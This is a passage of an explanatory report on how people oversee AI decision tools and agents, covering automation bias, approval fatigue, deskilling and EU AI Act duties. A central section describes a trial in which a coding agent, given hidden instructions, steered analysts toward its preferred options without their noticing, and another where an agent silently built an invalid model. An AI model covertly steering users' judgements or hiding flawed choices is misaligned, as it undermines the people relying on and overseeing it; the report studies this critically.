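These studies differ in so many ways that any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely one is that some people had evidence that could reveal the error and others didn't. In the meal experiment, the overlooked ingredient was in the picture. The physicians could only listen to the same recording again, without the patient's history or another test. Violence risk is even harder to check, because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

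Skill matters too, but the heart-sound trial shows that it isn't enough. From the second block onwards, the physicians were better on their own than the AI was, yet many still deferred to it. They had no good way to know this, because they apparently weren't told the correct diagnoses. Participants in the partial-explanation experiment engaged when they felt capable, which also suggests that people need some confidence in their own ability before a forcing step has much effect.

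The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked, so lack of time doesn't explain their errors. Motivation probably explains some of the variation. But in the meal experiment, even people who didn't enjoy effortful thinking benefited on the easier choice, so motivation may matter mainly when checking is hard.

If this is right, deciding first should help the caseworker most with claims where the payroll record or a phone call can settle a disagreement. She would also need to know how often the program is wrong about claims like the one in front of her. Otherwise she might write down "no fraud", see the 0.82, and conclude that she must have missed something.

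### Effects beyond a single session

Most of the evidence on forcing and reflection comes from single sessions, as de Jong points out, so we don't know whether the benefits last. People learn to dismiss warnings they see repeatedly, and they may also learn to answer reflective questions without thinking. By the third week, the caseworker might type "no other explanation" into the box before she has read the file. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which varying a warning's appearance slowed habituation to it. De Jong also worries that people who reflect only when a system prompts them could lose the habit of doing it unprompted.

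Forcing steps also slow people down, whereas employers usually buy AI tools to get through more work. A 30-second wait on each of forty flags would add 20 minutes to the caseworker's day. Her manager would notice the delay immediately but might never see the prevented errors in any report, so a rival product without the delay could look like the better choice. Experienced staff may also find it tedious or insulting to wait for advice they feel able to judge. De Jong considers adapting the steps to each user, but then the system or the employer has to decide who needs help with thinking.

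The benefits office could reduce these drawbacks by asking for a first answer on only one flag in five, chosen at random. If each answer took 30 seconds, the caseworker would spend four minutes a day on them and would have fewer chances to get used to the step. The office would still collect eight first answers a day, enough to notice within a few weeks if she and the program began to disagree much more often.

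## What becomes of expert judgement when an AI agent does the work?

The caseworker can compare a single fraud score with the file, but an AI agent would give her a finished investigation. Suppose the benefits office replaces the fraud program with an agent that opens each claim, finds the payroll record, compares it with the declared earnings, looks for other employers and drafts a letter stopping the payments. She still has to approve the letter, but by then the agent has made many choices she may not know about.

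For instance, the agent has to choose a period over which to compare earnings. In March, the warehouse worker received twice what he declared. Over a year of four-weekly pay, he would receive 13 × £900 = £11,700 and declare 12 × £900 = £10,800, a gap of about 8 per cent. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the monthly one suggests fraud and the yearly one suggests confusion about paydays. A caseworker who reads a clear, accurate report about March might never think to compare the yearly totals.

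### More material and more approvals

People already use agents for this kind of office work. Of the frequent users surveyed for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 70 per cent used them for data analysis and 55 per cent for administrative tasks.

A short instruction to an AI agent can produce a lot to review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four instructions, so reading its roughly 9,600 words of output would take 40 minutes at 240 words a minute. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have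 responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

Small error rates also add up over a long series of choices. If an agent makes 40 independent choices and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it gets all 40 right only 45 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁰). In practice, an early mistake can spoil the steps that depend on it.

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the benefits agent handled forty claims in a seven-hour day and asked permission for ten actions on each, the caseworker would get 400 requests, about one a minute. Nearly all would be harmless, such as a request to open a payroll record. She could easily be clicking "approve" out of habit by the time the agent asked to stop a family's payments.

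### Fifty analysts and an agent with hidden preferences

The best evidence on what happens to expert judgement comes from a randomised trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 analysts who practise causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) to spend about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory service for the farms in a fictional cooperative. The analysts had to recommend whether to expand or discontinue the service.

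On the way, they faced four decisions that a competent analyst could defend either way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare farms' productivity levels, adjusted for other differences, or the changes in their productivity over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the service
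- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option a participant's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

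Across the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

| What the agent's preference affected | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
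| Switching from a position the participant had already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with the participant's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |

Participants who had already taken a position switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, but only about 7 per cent of the time when it agreed. On 77 per cent of the decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view yet.

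The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and could be due to chance. Each person made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions, so the trial was less able to detect an effect on the recommendation. The cooperative's board had also said it wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, which may have left the agent less room to influence the recommendation directly.

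The agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical decisions were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This makes sense, because the estimate depends largely on how the analyst measures productivity and which farms they count. With only 50 people, though, the 82 per cent is a rough figure.

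Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. Late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it's a reason to be more careful with the borderline results.

The agent also had instructions to take a side, which may make it more persuasive than an ordinary one. But ordinary agents also favour certain options. KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. People who know their subject better might be harder to sway, although in the trial neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

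### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, 77 per cent of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15 per cent figure is less damning than it appears, because someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally talk about farms and yields, and may not think to add where the idea came from. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Still, a manager reading their justifications would have been unlikely to learn how much the agent had contributed.

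People gave misleading accounts of their judgement long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

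### Is it a fault to follow a defensible suggestion?

Both options were defensible each time, so an analyst who followed the agent did not make a mistake. The usual measures of overreliance don't apply, because they require a right answer. If an analyst has no opinion on how to weight farms, taking a sensible suggestion from a capable assistant seems at least as good as tossing a coin.

The analysts did well with the agent in other ways. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares them with analysts who worked without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with the agent, and the median times were 90 and 65 minutes. The coin flips only decided which way each agent leaned, not who used one, so differences between the two groups of analysts could account for part of the gap. But the gap is very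 large, and it would be odd to tell these analysts to stop using the agent to protect their judgement.

The case against them is that a client pays an expert partly to know which choices matter. On 39 per cent of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The cooperative's board would receive a recommendation without learning that a different, equally respectable analysis might have reversed it. Turner similarly worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgements its author barely considered.

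An analyst can reasonably accept the agent's suggestion on how to weight farms, as long as she knows the weighting was a choice and tells the board if the alternative weighting would change the result.

### When many teams share one agent's preferences

If ten teams analyse the same question separately and nine reach the same answer, readers take this as strong evidence for that answer. If the teams were choosing between two defensible options and, without an agent, were equally likely to pick either, at least nine would agree about 2 per cent of the time. If all ten used an agent with the same preference and followed it 86 per cent of the time, at least nine would agree about 58 per cent of the time. Readers would learn almost nothing about the question from that agreement, because it would result from the agent's preference.

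凤凰网 reports that the researchers warned of such a false consensus, including in research on AI safety. Anthropic raises a similar concern in connection with a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. It says AI's distinctive analytical choices could "stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. The same AI can influence the work of many teams at once, while a persuasive senior colleague can impose her preferences only on the teams she works with.

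Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may help a little, since participants with an opposing view gave way less often than participants overall (60 per cent compared with 86 per cent). But most of them still gave way, so hearing the best argument for each option is probably more useful.

### Finishing the work and understanding it

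In the judgement-call trial, the agent's suggestions were all defensible. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, by contrast, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task on which an agent's default answer was wrong. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud as they used an agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

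Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction. The model's accuracy, about 90 per cent or more, looked excellent but was meaningless. The benefits agent would make the same mistake if it defined fraud as "missing payslip and several house moves" and then reported that missing payslips and house moves predict fraud. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 produced one with this flaw.

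People who delegated more to the AI finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The seven participants who best understood their own work had completed 30 per cent of the task on average, compared with 76 per cent for the other eleven whom the researchers could assess. Two designers completed the whole task but could not explain any of their work. A data scientist who said "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it" had a perfect score for understanding but had finished only an eighth of the task.

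On average, data science experts scored 51 per cent for understanding and novices scored 22 per cent. But expertise did not help those who handed all the work to the agent. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who gave the work to three subagents and ran out of time before he could review it. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident in the result, but their work was no better.

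Participants had only 30 minutes, whereas job applicants given the same task had several days. With more time, the careful experts might have finished, so the deadline may partly explain the trade-off. The sample was also small and came from one company. But many people use agents because they are short of time, and a manager can more easily notice an unfinished notebook than an invalid one.

### How experienced users supervise agents

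Usage data give a more favourable picture of expertise. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, each instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about twelve for an expert. Evidence such as passing tests showed success in 15 per cent of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users with intermediate or greater expertise.

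Experts may be able to delegate more because they give more precise instructions and know what to check. But a language model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a user could look more expert simply because the session went smoothly. A session could also be rated a success despite the flaw in the employee model, because the code ran and the user might well have been pleased with it.

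The same analysis found that users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These shares may overstate how much users relied on their own judgement. In the judgement-call trial, participants formally made every decision but mostly chose what the agent suggested.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. But interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

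This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt.

### Does the design of agents work against oversight?

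Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers mostly measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat the needs of the person supervising them as a separate matter. That person has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has done and anticipate harm, while the relevant details scroll past in logs faster than anyone can read. The less often she has to step in, the less she knows about the situation when she must. This is a modern form of Bainbridge's irony of automation.

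They want developers to add pauses at important moments and build interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want organisations to rotate staff, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. The benefits agent, for example, could open records freely but stop before drafting a letter, and it could show the caseworker which period it had used to compare earnings. These proposals draw on earlier research into automation and human attention. Questions that force people to think about an agent's plan have had mixed results, which suggests that the details of each pause will matter.

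The best reply is in Anthropic's usage report: people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Agents can also help with supervision by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions Anthropic sampled from its wider business traffic appeared irreversible.

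This reply works well for visible failures, such as a crashed program or a deleted file, but less well for judgement calls. Nothing went visibly wrong in the farming analysis, so an analyst who waited for a reason to intervene would have waited the whole hour. Mitchell and colleagues are right that people need help to notice such choices, but the reply is useful for deciding where to put the pauses. For example, the caseworker would do better with 40 requests a day about stopping payments than with 400 about everything.

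### What transparency could mean for agents

People who build agents don't agree on what users should see. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems in which several agents pass work to one another. Some wanted transparency about limits, and one remarked that products list what they can do but rarely what they can't. Others wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could find bugs, or wanted logs for tracing the agents' exchanges step by step. One thought developers need this detail but users are better served by summaries.

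A summary can omit what the user needs. Suppose one benefits agent reads the payroll record and a second writes the report. If the first passes on that the warehouse worker's income doubled in March but leaves out the payment dates, the second can't recognise four-weekly pay, and neither can a caseworker who reads only the report. A full log would show where the dates were left out, but she would need a reason to look. The interviewees built the systems they used, so they probably found logs easier to read than she would.

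*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 scientists who might use agents. They wanted to check whether an agent had followed the requested method, which files it had opened and which sources it had left out. Omissions are the hardest to check, because a scientist can compare a summary with the papers it cites but not with a contradictory paper it never mentions. Ai2 proposes testing agents for omissions in advance, using literature reviews for which the testers already know what conflicting evidence exists.

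Turner suggests an easier step for analysts, who can give the agent written instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent person might choose differently. The caseworker's report could then include a line such as "Compared by month, he received 100 per cent more than he declared; compared over a year, 8 per cent more." She could read that in a few seconds. The agent might still fail to list the choice that mattered most, so the office would need to compare some of these lists with the full logs.

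## What happens in workplaces over months and years?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. At work, people use the same tool for months, answer to supervisors and can look things up. Field studies capture more of this, but researchers can't ethically plant errors in decisions about real families, so one of the most useful field studies relies on errors that happened by accident.

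### Screeners who doubted a faulty score

At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores most calls from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had given the program wrong inputs, often zeros for families that had a history. In an observational study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

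When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls the program marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Lower on the scale, overestimated scores made no clear difference to their decisions. This is discouraging for the benefits office, because a wrong fraud flag is also an overestimate.

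The workers may not have noticed the errors in the scores, since someone who ignored the program and read the family's records would also have investigated more of the underestimated calls. But the workers didn't ignore the program completely. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 per cent of the calls whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, up from 58 per cent before. They probably treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

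De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why this worked. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which were correct even when the program's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The program displayed only a number, not its inputs. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault or led workers to think they needn't open the records. The study couldn't test any of these explanations.

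### Bail judges who override an algorithm

A person with the right records can fairly easily improve on a score calculated from the wrong ones, but improving on an algorithm that works as intended is harder. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in an American city who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who missed court or were arrested again. They overrode 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

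A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both assess defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the judges worked in rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random. The researchers could use the variation between lenient and strict judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. The study is therefore quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers used nearly random assignments that they hadn't made themselves.

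At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges worked from the same kind of report as the others, and both groups generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records suggest that the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state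 address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

Unrelated cases also affected the worse judges. After they heard that police had arrested a defendant for a serious violent crime while he was on release, they released fewer of the next defendants they saw. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows a drop of around 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. They had about as many years of experience as the worse judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

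So extra information helps only people who know which parts of it matter. The dates of the warehouse worker's payments are useful to the caseworker because they bear on whether he hid income. A notorious fraud case from last month has nothing to do with him, but it may make her more likely to confirm the flag. The benefits office could use the same method to find out which caseworkers override flags well, provided it assigned claims at random and investigated some of the overturned flags.

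### When a recommendation changes the cost of a decision

A recommendation can influence people even if it tells them nothing new. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the release goes badly.

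Elections had a similar effect in an observational study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

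The pressure can also come from supervisors. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, another observational study, examined a tool that advised American immigration officers on whom to detain. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. It now made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. If the benefits office lowered its threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, it shouldn't assume that caseworkers would overturn all the additional weak flags.

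### Fewer clinical errors, but little change for patients

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. The tool, AI Consult, runs whenever an officer finishes a section of the notes. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. The officer can ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red alert, though they don't have to act on it.

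*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients.

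| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI |
| Treatment plan | 13% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high with AI |
| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance. In the randomised trial, one busy clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but 9 per cent of the other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. So a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

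In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that better decisions might not change patients' health much because many patients would have recovered anyway. The trial also followed patients for only 14 days. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might not have seemed any worse two weeks later.

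Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The experts who rated the visits saw only what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write down more. This probably doesn't explain everything, because Korom and colleagues also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions. In the randomised trial, patients' antibiotics cost about 15 cents less on average with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

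In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues for whom the system logged the alerts without showing them. Penda then coached the clinicians who saw the alerts, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with other people's. Their rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

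This campaign rewarded agreement with the tool, which is sensible only if the alerts are good. Most seem to have been good, since experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the later trial rated 92 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only about 20 per cent and ignored 23 per cent, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28 per cent of cases. Underreliance was the bigger problem here. But the experts considered about 4 per cent of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician whose manager counts unresolved alerts has a reason to follow those too.

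### Faster diagnoses and falling use

Another medical tool saved doctors time without making them more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed three written cases. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union, and the rest used their ordinary resources. Physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case and got 33.3 per cent right, while the others took 206 seconds and got 35.0 per cent right.

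According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), both groups were 22 to 23 per cent accurate before they looked anything up, so the software helped about as much as ordinary research in less than half the time. However, physicians who used it were on average 57 per cent confident in diagnoses that were right a third of the time. The study used only three cases, all difficult, and a different three might have given a different result.

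An AI tool doesn't always save time, though. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without one. Those with the model were more accurate than both the other students and the model alone. Perhaps they used the extra time to question the model's output, but the trials differed in other ways too.

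People under pressure may stop opening a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of 1,138 patients in two emergency units, one of which had an AI tool. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study, although experts had rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 per cent. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 70 per cent of patients at the start of a shift would use it for 39 per cent after four hours and 14 per cent after eight.

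Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue, but this part of the study is observational, and other explanations also fit. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was useful. Doctors were much more likely to use it when they consulted radiologists, which suggests that they were at least partly choosing when to use it.

Penda had a similar problem with an early version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves and used in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda solved this by making the tool run automatically. Timing also mattered. Penda had considered showing alerts when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. An automatic tool has the opposite weakness, because a tired person still sees its advice but can skip checking it. The caseworker sees the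 fraud score on every flag, however late in the day, but has to decide each time whether to open the payroll record.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Speed is also an issue in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is still contested. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

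The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public doesn't know what the system recommended or how carefully anyone checked the recommendation. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who consulted only the same records might have approved the target even with plenty of time to check.

### The irony of automation

The Allegheny screeners had learned their job before the program arrived, so Bainbridge's warning that skills decay without practice may matter more over time. Machines tend to fail in unusual situations, so taking over from one requires more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge noted the irony that a very reliable system may need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely do the work themselves.

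Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether the same will be true of screeners hired after the program arrived, but their data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after its arrival, which is too soon to tell. In the benefits office, the caseworker may recognise four-weekly pay because she spent years reading files without a score, experience that a colleague who started this spring doesn't have.

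### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. The work they cite includes *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a tool that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

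Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop. But the study is observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The study also can't distinguish doctors who had become worse at recognising adenomas from doctors who had got used to waiting for a highlight, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

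An aid can also make experts perform worse while they use it. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers. With computer assistance, the six most skilled became less likely to detect difficult cancers. They had not necessarily lost any skill, because they might have done as well as ever with the aid switched off.

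Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. This group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

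Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write or fix the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison wasn't randomised, and the keener learners may have asked more questions. The trial also covered only a single session, and someone who uses the library every day may catch up.

The evidence is weaker for office work in general. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of how they used AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it together.

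These are self-reports from one point in time, so they don't show that anyone's ability declined. Using AI to think less about a routine email may also be reasonable. Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking gradually changes.

### Can working with AI build skill?

Penda's experience suggests that clinicians can learn from an AI tool as they use it. Over the earlier study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered an initial red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, because clinicians were avoiding the problems before the tool pointed them out. But some of the fall could be because Penda was still adjusting the alerts in the first month to reduce unnecessary ones, and clinicians may have learned what to write in the notes to avoid alerts. A stronger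 test would be to switch the tool off for a few weeks and see whether the improvement lasted.

If the clinicians did learn, it may be partly because AI Consult comments after they have written something, so a red alert corrects their own attempt. The colonoscopy software, by contrast, highlights a growth while the doctor is still looking for it, and the programmers who had the assistant write their code also got the answer without making an attempt. This is a guess, because no trial has compared help before and after an attempt with the same tool and the same people, but it fits what teachers know about practice and feedback.

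The benefits office could test this cheaply. If the caseworker judged one flag in five before seeing its score, as suggested earlier, she would get practice and the office would have a record of her unaided judgement. The office would have to investigate a random sample of those claims, including some she had cleared, and tell her the results. After a year, it could compare her first hundred checked answers with her last hundred. It should do the same for the colleague who started this spring, who has no earlier skill to lose but may not be acquiring any.

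## What must the law and the organisation provide for oversight to work?

Neither EU nor UK law expressly requires a benefits office to prove that its caseworkers catch a program's mistakes. The law does regulate what the supplier must tell the office, who may review the flags and what a claimant can find out, but many of these duties don't apply yet. The caseworker's office pays in pounds, so UK law applies to it, but suppose first that an office in an EU country uses the same program.

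### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The fraud program almost certainly belongs there, because a confirmed flag stops payments. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the office the "deployer".

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
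|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Support for staff in learning about AI | Applies |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and known risks | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
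| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | A clear explanation, for an affected person who asks, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026 |

The postponement came in July, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One stated reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Omnibus also weakened Article 4. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations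 must still support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the office does not significantly change its program's design, the caseworker could be without the protection of Articles 14 and 26 until then.

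*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the article covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if there is a human in the loop. It is unclear whether the article applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, but the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its outright bans, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Read literally, this means the warehouse worker can't yet use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the office, though a court might read it more generously.

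### When does a confirmed flag count as a human decision?

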